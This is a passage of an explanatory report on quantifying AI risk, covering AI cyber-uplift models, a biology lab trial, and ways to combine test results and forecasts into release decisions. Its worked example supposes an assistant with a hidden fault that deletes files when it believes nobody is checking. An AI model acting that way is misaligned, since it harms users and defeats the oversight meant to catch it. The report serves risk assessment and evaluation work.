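The percentages in the last column describe uncertainty about the average annual loss, not variation from year to year. That variation would be fairly small for invoice fraud, since the model predicts 540 successes a year, but it dominates for rare attacks. If sabotage of a power grid does €10 billion of damage and succeeds 0.01 times a year on average, the expected annual damage is €100 million, but the chance of any damage in a given year is only about 1%.

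### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that damage was higher than the baseline at the AI capabilities of October 2025. They set that capability level from two results: Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench, and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of those on BountyBench. Invoice fraud by amateurs showed the largest increase. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every task on both benchmarks. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the "current" estimates are out of date.

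The researchers found that neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more from AI, and that none of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

The researchers deliberately left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so finding uplift in seven of the remaining nine is not a broad finding about cybercrime. It would have been more surprising if most of those nine had shown no uplift.

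The two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, may also be partly due to the method. The researchers used language models to simulate experts for most of the estimates, and these simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the invoice example, a baseline with a best guess of €10 million and a long upper tail can have a mean of €16 million. If the simulated experts raise the best guess to €12 million but give a narrow, symmetrical range, the mean is also €12 million, so the expected loss appears to fall by a quarter even though the best guess rose.

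The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. That is reasonable because an error in the baseline number of criminals affects the totals both with and without AI, so it cancels out of their ratio. But a narrowed range doesn't cancel out, so even the direction of a small change is uncertain.

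The risk models leave out improvements in defence, which makes their damage estimates too high. They also cover only a few kinds of attack, so they understate total cyber risk. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or money), so the experts had to judge an AI model's skill at it from how well the model solved technical puzzles. Entirely new attacks are also hard to model, because their baseline is zero and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero.

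### People and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model has ten factors, and the full set of questions required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. After the first round, the experts discussed their differences in an online workshop, then estimated again.

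The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, if attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. Modest differences in each factor can therefore explain why the human estimates of total uplift were sometimes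 more than ten times higher.

The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. If their estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, the totals for those scenarios are underestimates. Nobody knows the true values, though, so the human estimates could instead be too high.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with other language models and got more mixed results. For the quantities in the ransomware scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than people did for the more capable AI systems, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the human ones. Simulated experts therefore don't always give low estimates.

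Giving one model several roles adds little variety. In the first round, estimates from two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same role played by two models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of each other's views, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five roles played by Claude should therefore count as much less than five independent opinions, and their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

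Lorenz and Fritz also checked their simulated panels against known answers by having them predict an AI system's score on a security benchmark from other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, far less than a forecast that used the other systems' average score. This supports using these models to predict benchmark results. It is much weaker support for their estimates of how many criminals will take up ransomware, because they can't infer that from a list of similar cases.

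### Do the numbers only make guesses look objective?

A causal model contains many inputs that nobody can measure, and its builders can choose their values freely. Raising each of ten multiplied factors by 50% multiplies the result by about 58. An analyst who wants an alarming or reassuring result can therefore reach it without choosing any single value that looks unreasonable. The analyst can also choose the scenarios, benchmarks and experts. The final figure is still a guess, but the probability distributions and decimal places can make it look like a measurement.

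More detailed models can make this worse. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which may give a false sense of accuracy while relying heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. If one expert calls a risk "moderate" and another calls it "serious", they may not know whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the amount of damage. If one estimates 1,200 attackers and the other 5,000, they know to look into why their estimates of the number of attackers differ.

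When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, asking for numbers exposed a mistake that a verbal rating of the risk would probably have hidden. Both panels of simulated experts estimated ransom sizes below the baseline, which made no sense. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two to get $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim does pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

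The reply justifies publishing the numbers, but it doesn't make the total reliable enough to act on. Finding a disagreement also helps only if somebody can resolve it, and for many factors there is no evidence to settle it. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks.

A company can still limit its freedom to adjust the result by fixing the scenarios, the experts and the rule for excluding answers before anyone sees a total, and by publishing how the result changes with each input. In the invoice example, the expected loss would be €19.8 million instead of €29.7 million if AI did not increase the number of attempts. A reader who doubts that criminals would send more messages can see how much that assumption changes the estimate.

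Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. Two models may give very different totals but still rank two safeguards in the same order by how much damage they prevent, which may be enough to choose between them. The shared ranking is weaker evidence if the inputs to both models came from the same experts.

### Testing one step with people

Researchers can test a single step in a causal model of a catastrophe by running an experiment in which some people get help from AI and others don't, but nobody can validate the whole model by counting catastrophes.

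*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. Language models had been outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory work, and the trial tested whether they would help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet only or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

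The main outcome was success in all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models helped people finish, but its results are also compatible with the models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

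The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the researchers would have needed at least 250 people in each group.

Results short of full success were more favourable to the language models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the procedures. The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

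The transcripts suggest where the written tests failed as predictors. The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in another task they often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

In a causal risk model, this trial provides evidence about one factor, a beginner's chance of completing the laboratory work. An expert who had predicted a fivefold increase in that chance from the benchmark scores would have to lower the estimate substantially, while one who had predicted a 50% increase would have no reason to change it. The other factors, such as how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how many would die, remain as uncertain as before.

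The result is also limited to mid-2025 models, used by people who were mostly undergraduates and had eight weeks. Later models may give fewer wrong answers, and a determined group could take longer or include a trained biologist. An experiment can only test existing systems, so Murray and colleagues prefer to have experts estimate the effects of benchmark scores that no system has reached yet.

Analysts can use each method to check the other. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of such trials with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model. If a panel of experts predicted the results of several biology trials, an analyst could use the outcomes to recalibrate the panel's estimates for AI models that nobody has tested in a laboratory.

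## How should several test results and several forecasters be combined?

Before a release, a company may need to combine a dozen test results and several people's forecasts. Test results and forecasts need different methods because a test result is a single piece of evidence, while a forecaster's probability already combines many pieces, often including test results that the other forecasters also used.

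### Two results from related tests

Suppose 1 in 100 assistants like the company's has a hidden fault, such as deleting files when it believes nobody is checking. Test A flags 80% of faulty assistants and 20% of sound ones. Test B flags 50% and 10%. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the fault is present divided by its probability if the fault is absent, so a flag has a ratio of 4 in test A and 5 in test B. If both tests flag the company's assistant, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds (the odds before testing) by both ratios:

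1/99 × 4 × 5 = 20/99

These odds correspond to a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

The calculation counts some evidence twice if the tests overlap. Suppose test B uses test A's scenarios with a stricter rule for raising a flag, so A flags every assistant that B flags. Once B has flagged an assistant, A's flag adds nothing, and the odds are only 5/99, or about 5%. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 assistants, of which 100 are faulty:

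| How the tests are related | Faulty, both flag | Sound, both flag | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 198 | 17% |
| A flags everything that B flags | 50 | 990 | 4.8% |
| Independent detections, shared false alarms | 40 | 990 | 3.9% |

In the last row, two flags are weaker evidence than B's flag alone, because A repeats all of B's false alarms but misses a fifth of the faults that B finds. The correct factor for test A is its likelihood ratio given B's result:

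P(A flags, given a fault and B's flag) / P(A flags, given no fault and B's flag)

This is 4 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0.8 in the third. To measure it, the company would have to run both tests on many assistants that it knows to be faulty or sound. Without that data, it can report the range from 4% to 17% and explain that the upper end assumes independent tests.

The same problem arises with failure counts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an example in which a model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one evaluation and 18 of 20 in another. If the evaluations share no tasks, the evaluator can add the counts to get 30 failures in 40. If the evaluator doesn't know how many tasks they share, averaging the counts to 15 in 20 avoids counting any task twice. Both methods give a failure rate of 75%, but with a uniform prior the 95% interval is about 60% to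 86% for the sum and 53% to 89% for the average.

### The effective number of signals

When several tests measure the same quantity, a short formula gives the cost of overlap. If k measurements have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. Ten signals correlated at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more signals of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/ρ, which is 2. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula gives the exact loss of precision only if the errors are equally large.

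Whether two tests are redundant depends on the correlation between their errors, not their scores. Two good tests will rank models similarly because some models really are safer, so similar rankings don't prove that one test is redundant. Measuring errors requires known answers, which are easier to get for graders than for safety tests.

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the formula to 21 grader configurations that checked product data for online shops. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so a different model adds more independent information than a new prompt for the same model. The panel still did better than any single member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), however, a panel of nine graders from seven families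 did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset.

### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model explains many test results by a few hidden quantities. The best known is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

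P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, a model of ability 2 has a 73% chance of passing a task of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance of passing one of difficulty 4. Software finds the values that best fit all the results. Evaluators can then compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests have enough tasks or models in common. The method assumes that results are independent once ability and difficulty are known, so near-duplicate tasks still make its estimates look more certain than they are.

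A single ability score can hide the information that matters most for risk. Suppose one model passes half of 50 hacking tasks and half of 50 persuasion tasks, while another passes 90% of the hacking tasks and 10% of the persuasion tasks. If all the tasks have the same discrimination, the estimated ability depends only on the number of passes, so both models get the same score even though the second is much better at hacking.

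Letting discrimination vary between tasks can make this worse. The method gives little weight to tasks whose results don't follow general ability, so it could give almost none to a sabotage test if the tendency to sabotage is unrelated to other skills. Evaluators can fit a separate hidden quantity for each risk and look for tasks whose results the statistical model predicts badly.

Different tests can also agree because they both reflect general quality. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that this may explain why the WildChat and Petri rankings were so similar. If it does, the two rankings should not count as independent pieces of evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour.

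### Average, weighted and worst-case scores

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on these risks with 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They altered each item in four small ways, such as changing its wording or asking the model to reconsider, and also placed it in a longer simulated work scenario. Higher scores are safer.

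Their average gives the small alterations and the scenarios equal weight. Their worst-case score takes each item's lowest result across all the altered versions, then averages these minimums over the items. The table shows both for four models, along with a weighted average that gives the small alterations 80% of the weight, as might suit a product with few long tasks:

| Model | Average | 80% small alterations | Worst case |
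|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.74 | 74.60 | 53.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 72.52 | 35.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 76.06 | 50.28 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 77.10 | 49.28 |

Each rule gives a different order. Qwen is last of the four by the average and first by the weighted average. Llama is slightly ahead of Gemma on average but more than 14 points behind in the worst case, and it falls from 11th to 13th among all 18 models. The differences of about 0.1 points in the first column are too small to mean anything, but the worst-case gap is large enough to be meaningful.

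A weighted average of test results suits a forecast for ordinary use if the weights match how often each kind of request occurs. A worst-case score is more relevant to a forecast about an attacker who can reword a request until it works.

Worst-case scores also fall as evaluators add more versions of each item. A model that handles each of five versions correctly 90% of the time, with independent failures, handles all five correctly only 59% of the time. If it instead always failed on the same tenth of the items, its worst-case score would be 90%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same number of versions of each item.

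A minimum is also sensitive to faulty items. A human rater checked 96 altered items and found that 83% still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. A model's worst result may therefore come from an altered item that no longer tests that harm.

Emmerson and colleagues also let users include capability in the score, since an unsafe model can do more damage if it is more capable. With a safety score s, a capability score c and a chosen weight w, the formula is

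s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model scores 90 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 70 and 20. With w = 0, the first model leads by 90 to 70. With w = 0.5, the second leads by 75 to 60. No experiment can determine the right w, because it depends on how users want to trade off safe behaviour against limited ability. The combined score also isn't a probability of harm.

A total calculated by any of these rules can hide a serious weakness. Google's models score 60.9 on the dashboard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the average of 97.2 on a benchmark of direct harmful requests and 24.6 on a benchmark of requests specific enough to be operationally useful. Readers may also misunderstand what a total covers. In a survey of 21 dashboard users, only 10 agreed that they understood what the score does not represent.

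### Averaging forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give a 1%, 5% and 20% chance that the assistant will cause a serious incident in its first month. Averaging the probabilities, which statisticians call linear pooling, gives 8.7%. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead:

(−4.60 − 2.94 − 1.39)/3 = −2.98

This converts back to a probability of about 4.9%. A company that delays releases when the risk is above 5% would release under this rule and delay under the other.

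The rules differ mainly in how they treat very low forecasts. If the first forecaster said 0.01% instead of 1%, the average probability would barely change, from 8.7% to 8.3%, but the log-odds average would fall from 4.9% to 1.1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this sensitivity to experts' low probabilities as an advantage of logarithmic pooling. For catastrophic risks, it is also a weakness, because one overconfident low forecast can nearly cancel out the others' higher ones.

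Tammet and colleagues show that the right rule for combining forecasts depends on where the numbers come from. Averaging probabilities is correct when each forecast assumes a different possible situation, such as a different set of safeguards, and exactly one of those situations applies. Averaging log-odds is correct when everyone reports the same evidence, or when two forecasters with independent evidence both report log-odds twice as large as they should be.

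If forecasters have independent evidence, neither average is right. Suppose one team saw only test A's flag and reports 3.9%, while another saw only test B's and reports 4.8%. Either average gives about 4.3%, but the two flags together imply 17% if the tests are independent. Multiplying the teams' odds gives 0.2%, because both teams started from the 1% base rate and the calculation counts it twice. Dividing the product by the prior odds corrects this and gives 17%.

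In simulations with two independent sources, averaging probabilities scored about a fifth lower than the correct rule. When only one of the two reports applied to each case, multiplying the odds did worse than always answering 50%.

### Extremising

Extremising means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the forecast away from 50%. If two forecasters start from 50%, see independent evidence and both arrive at 80%, their combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%. Averaging would leave the forecast at 80%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that when forecasters have different information, extremising their average slightly is more likely to improve it than to worsen it.

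For rare harms, the adjustment to a combined forecast should push it away from the base rate, because the usual push away from 50% can go in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and three forecasters with separate evidence of danger all say 5%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 lowers the forecast to 1.2%. But each forecaster's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 5.2, and three independent ratios of that size raise the probability from 1% to about 59%.

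If all three forecasters had read the same test report, the right combined forecast would still be 5%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that extremising is less justified the more information forecasters share, and that sometimes the combined forecast should be made less extreme instead.

Agreement between forecasters is also weaker grounds for confidence when they share information, and AI forecasters share a lot of it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one extreme case, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that models can also give the same wrong answer confidently, although its sample was small and the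 result wasn't statistically significant.

### Weighting forecasters by their record

For any question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean. If no incident occurs in the example with forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20%, the average forecast's squared error is 0.0142 − 0.0067 = 0.0075. The average forecast's squared error is therefore never larger than the forecasters' average, but it can be larger than that of the best forecaster, who in this case said 1% and has a squared error of 0.0001.

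An alternative is to learn weights from past forecasts. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for probabilities without internet search, then tested ways of combining the probabilities on 94 questions whose answers came after the models' training. The Brier score was 0.313 for the average probability and 0.343 for the median, and the log-odds average did worse than both. A weighted combination fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241.

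Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The simple average did worse than that, and the learned weights did only slightly better. The learned weights did capture some information, since the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.63. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors were unlike the others', rather than to the most accurate models.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used much more data from the ForecastBench contest. They combined pairs of AI forecasters and compared each pair with a stronger single forecaster:

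| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the stronger forecaster | Pairs that beat or matched both members |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Average probability | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average log-odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise that in 11 of 16 groups of forecasters, at least one learned pair matched or beat the group's best member. But this result depends on the most successful pair in each group, identified after the answers were known, and most groups had dozens of pairs. The 28% is closer to what someone choosing a pair in advance could expect. The learned weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can recalibrate forecasts as well as combine them, though the researchers report that recalibration alone generally can't explain the gains. Using more than three forecasters brought no consistent improvement.

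When forecasts are combined, a model whose errors differ from the others' can help more than a more accurate model. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. The best combination used four of them. Excluding Grok 4, only the third most accurate model, lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The researchers work for a forecasting company and chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so the exact gains are uncertain.

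Pooling forecasts doesn't always improve accuracy. In a contest about new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the best single model beat almost every combination, including one of all 20 models. The only exception was a pair of strong models, whose advantage wasn't statistically significant. Including much weaker forecasters in an average can hurt accuracy more than the variety in their errors helps it.

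These studies had far more resolved questions than a company has past releases. With ten earlier forecasts, learned weights would mostly reflect luck, so roughly equal weights are safer unless a forecaster's record is clearly bad. The company can improve the pool more reliably by choosing forecasters who use different evidence and methods. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting both how diverse the models are and how much their evidence overlaps when evaluating groups of AI agents.

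### When to report disagreement

Some disagreements between forecasters need resolving before their forecasts are averaged. If one forecaster counted only deleted files as serious incidents and another also counted misdirected messages, they answered different questions. A forecaster who misread the question, like the expert in SaferAI's study who apparently overlooked the baseline, needs to answer again.

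Other disagreements depend on a fact the company could check. Suppose the forecaster who said 1% believes the confirmation step stops nearly all harmful actions, and the one who said 20% believes users click through it without reading. The average of 8.7% describes neither situation. Reporting both forecasts with their reasons shows the company it should test the confirmation step.

The company also needs the individual forecasts, not just their average, to extend a forecast to a longer period or update it after months without an incident. Suppose the monthly risk stays constant, and each of the three forecasters is equally likely to be right about it. Applying the average of 8.7% to every month gives a 66% chance of at least one incident in a year. The correct method is to calculate the yearly chance from each forecast, which gives 11%, 46% and 93%, and then average the results, which gives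 50%. After six months without an incident, the low forecasts are more credible, and the estimated risk for the next month falls from 8.7% to 5.1%.

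## When should a forecast change the decision to release?

A forecast matters to a release decision only if some value of it would change what the company does. The cost–loss rule gives that value. Meteorologists use it for decisions such as whether to salt the roads before a possible frost.

Let p be the probability of an event that would cause a loss L, and let C be the cost of a measure that would fully prevent it. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the company pays C whether or not the event would have happened. The measure is therefore worth its cost when

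pL > C, or p > C/L

A $10,000 precaution against a $1 million loss is worth taking if the loss is more than 1% likely. Raising the forecast from 0.5% to 2% would therefore change the decision, but raising it from 30% to 60% would not, because the company should take the precaution either way. Calibration matters most for forecasts near this threshold, the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss (C/L), which can be far below 1% for severe harms.

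Most safeguards prevent only part of the harm. If a safeguard prevents a share e of it, the break-even probability rises to C/(eL). For events that can happen many times, the expected number of events replaces the probability.

### The invented example, continued

After correcting for the grader's mistakes, the company with the new assistant expects 12.5 harmful actions per 100,000 sessions, or about 125 in a month of 1 million sessions. Suppose each harmful action costs $2,000 on average, and the company can pay $150,000 a month for a safeguard that prevents 80% of them.

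| Per month | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 125 | 25 |
| Loss from them | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $150,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $200,000 |

The safeguard saves $50,000 a month on average. It breaks even at

150,000/(0.8 × 2,000 × 1,000,000) = 9.4 per 100,000

The estimate of 12.5 is above the break-even point, but the range is still 1.5 to 45 after people have read the flagged sessions. The safeguard would lose the company $126,000 a month at the low end and save it $570,000 a month at the high end.

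The $2,000 also combines two separate quantities. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, writes expected loss as

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

If users reverse four in five harmful actions before losing anything, and the fifth costs $10,000, the average loss is $2,000 per harmful action. An undo button would lower this average without making the assistant fail less often, so a company that looks only at failure rates would miss the button's value. Srivastava separately treats harm that occurs without a failure, such as misuse. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

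The answer also depends on whose losses the company counts. If customers bear 70% of the loss and the company counts only its own $600 per action, the break-even rate rises to 31 per 100,000 and the safeguard appears to cost more than it saves.

The decision to release needs the same comparison. With the safeguard, the new assistant costs $200,000 a month in harm and protection. If the current assistant costs $120,000 a month, the new one must bring at least $80,000 a month more in benefits to justify release.

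### What more testing could be worth

More testing has value only if a possible result would change the decision. Suppose the company describes its uncertainty about the failure rate with a gamma distribution, a common choice for event rates. The distribution has a mean of 12.5 per 100,000 and a shape parameter of 2, matching the 2 confirmed failures. There is then a 44% chance that the true rate is below 9.4 per 100,000, which is too low for the safeguard to be worth buying.

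A second test of 20,000 sessions has a 25% chance of finding no confirmed failures. If it finds none, the estimate would fall to 6.25 per 100,000, and dropping the safeguard would save $50,000 a month. One failure would put the estimate at break-even, and with two or more the company would keep the safeguard, as it would have without the test. The test is therefore worth 0.25 × $50,000, or $12,500, for each month the decision stands.

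| Further testing | Value per month |
|---|---|
| 20,000 sessions | $12,500 |
| 200,000 sessions | $26,000 |
| Perfect knowledge of the rate | $28,000 |

The last row shows the most that any measurement of this rate could be worth, so the company shouldn't pay more than that per month for one. If the safeguard cost only $20,000 a month, the second test would be worth nothing, because the estimate would stay far above the new break-even rate of 1.25 per 100,000 even if the test found no failures.

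If the 80% figure is a supplier's claim, testing the safeguard may be more worthwhile than running more sessions. At the estimated rate, the safeguard has to prevent at least 60% of harmful actions to pay for itself, so checking the claim could change the decision just as easily as more sessions could. The company can also release the product with the safeguard and keep testing, instead of delaying it to learn more.

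### When a limit gives a different answer

Some companies would prefer a limit to an average. Suppose the company's staff can repair the damage from at most 300 harmful actions a month, so it requires the upper end of the 95% interval to stay below 300. The table compares this limit with the cost–loss rule for three possible test results, all with a grader that finds 80% of failures:

| Confirmed failures | Monthly estimate | Upper end | Cost–loss rule | Limit of 300 |
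|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 62.5 | 350 | No safeguard | Safeguard |
| 2 in 20,000 | 125 | 450 | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| 200 in 2 million | 125 | 144 | Safeguard | No safeguard |

In the first row, the safeguard costs more than it saves on average, but the company can't rule out a rate its staff couldn't handle. In the last row, the company knows it's safely under the limit, but the safeguard would still save money.

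The cost–loss rule assumes that the 400th harmful action causes as large a loss as the fourth. A limit makes more sense when losses grow faster than the count, or when a bad enough month would do permanent damage. A limit also gives the company a reason to test more, because a larger test usually narrows the interval. But it doesn't take cost into account, and a company that followed only the limit would have no reason to prevent another 100 harmful actions after meeting it.

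### Between release and refusal

The safeguard is one of several options between an unrestricted release and no release. Another is to leave out a risky feature. In the company's tests, file management made up a tenth of all sessions but 3 of the 4 flagged sessions. Based on the partially pooled estimates, removing it would prevent only about 29% of the harm, compared with 75% based on the raw counts.

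A company can also release in stages. Suppose it first gives the assistant, with the safeguard, a tenth of its traffic for a month, and decides in advance to stop at the sixth confirmed harmful action. If the forecast is right, those 100,000 sessions will contain about 2.5 harmful actions, the grader will find 2, and the chance of stopping is only 1.7%. If the safeguard does nothing, the grader should find about 10, and the chance of stopping is 93%. Even if that rollout ran for the full month, the expected damage would be $25,000, compared with $250,000 at full traffic.

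A result below the limit should still change the forecast. If the company finds 5 confirmed harmful actions and combines them with the earlier estimate, the expected monthly number after full release rises from 25 to 44. If it finds none, the expected number falls to about 13. The higher figure could mean that the assistant attempts more harmful actions than expected or that the safeguard stops fewer. The company can tell which only if it also records the attempts that the safeguard blocks.

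Stopping rules also need a default for unclear cases. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for training runs and evaluations. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default causes some unnecessary pauses, and the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

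Staged release works best when harms are frequent enough to count, can be seen quickly and can be stopped. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the company's safety rules, argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse has relatively low stakes when the developer can withdraw the model, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it becomes large. This argument is plausible for fraud or ordinary hacking, but less reassuring for an attack whose first success could kill thousands. It also doesn't apply once others have downloaded the model's parameters, because the developer can no longer withdraw it.

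The forecast also goes out of date when the product changes. In Srivastava's scheme, each piece of evidence includes a description of the exact system tested, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If the company gave its assistant access to payments, it would have to repeat the tests that depend on the assistant's permissions, but it could keep the result of a test of how well the assistant reads invoices.

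### How late can a warning be?

Tests for dangerous capabilities may not reveal that a system has crossed a threshold until the system is well past it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay by placing tests and AI systems on a single scale of danger. The system's true level at time t is yₜ, and the system always fails tests for higher levels. For levels the system has reached, r(y) measures how likely the tests are to detect the capability at level y. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

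The probability of having detected a crossing of threshold y* is then

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y* to yₜ. If r is constant, this is

1 − e^(−r(yₜ − y*))

When the system crosses the threshold, yₜ equals y* and the probability of detection is zero. With r = 2, detection is 50% likely only once the system is 0.35 units past the threshold, and 95% likely at 1.5 units. The estimate is on average 1/r, or half a unit, too low. If no tests cover the levels just above the threshold, r is zero there, and the probability of detection stays at zero until the system reaches a level that the tests cover.

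A company can compensate by acting early. To have a 95% chance of a warning before a system reaches the danger level, it would have to set its trigger 1.5 units below that level. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers, which limit how long a large jump can go unnoticed. The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that one scale can rank every danger, so it is more useful for illustrating the problem than for predicting actual delays.

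A limited budget can lengthen the delay, since harder tests cost more. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, estimates that doubling the time a task takes a person roughly doubles the cost of having an AI system attempt it. A full evaluation in his simulation covers tasks that the system completes between 10% and 90% of the time. When the budget falls short, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Because these cost the most, halving the budget removes only the tasks that are more than about half as long as the longest one.

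The effect of the missing tasks depends on how evaluators calculate the result. Bova simulated progress from 2025 to 2030, with a danger threshold at tasks that take people about 12 days. One method weights the success rate at each difficulty level and adds up the results. Without the hardest tasks, a system can't earn the points for them, so this method detected the threshold crossing late or not at all unless the budget was nearly complete. The other method fits a curve of success against task length, as METR does for its time horizons, and detected the crossing on time even after large cuts.

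Bova recommends the fitted curve, but the simulation gives it an advantage because the simulated systems follow curves of the same shape. Real results may not follow such curves, and a fitted horizon can be unreliable, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation also assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. If it doubled every three and a half months, a system would go twice as many doublings past the threshold during the same delay.

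### The rules OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

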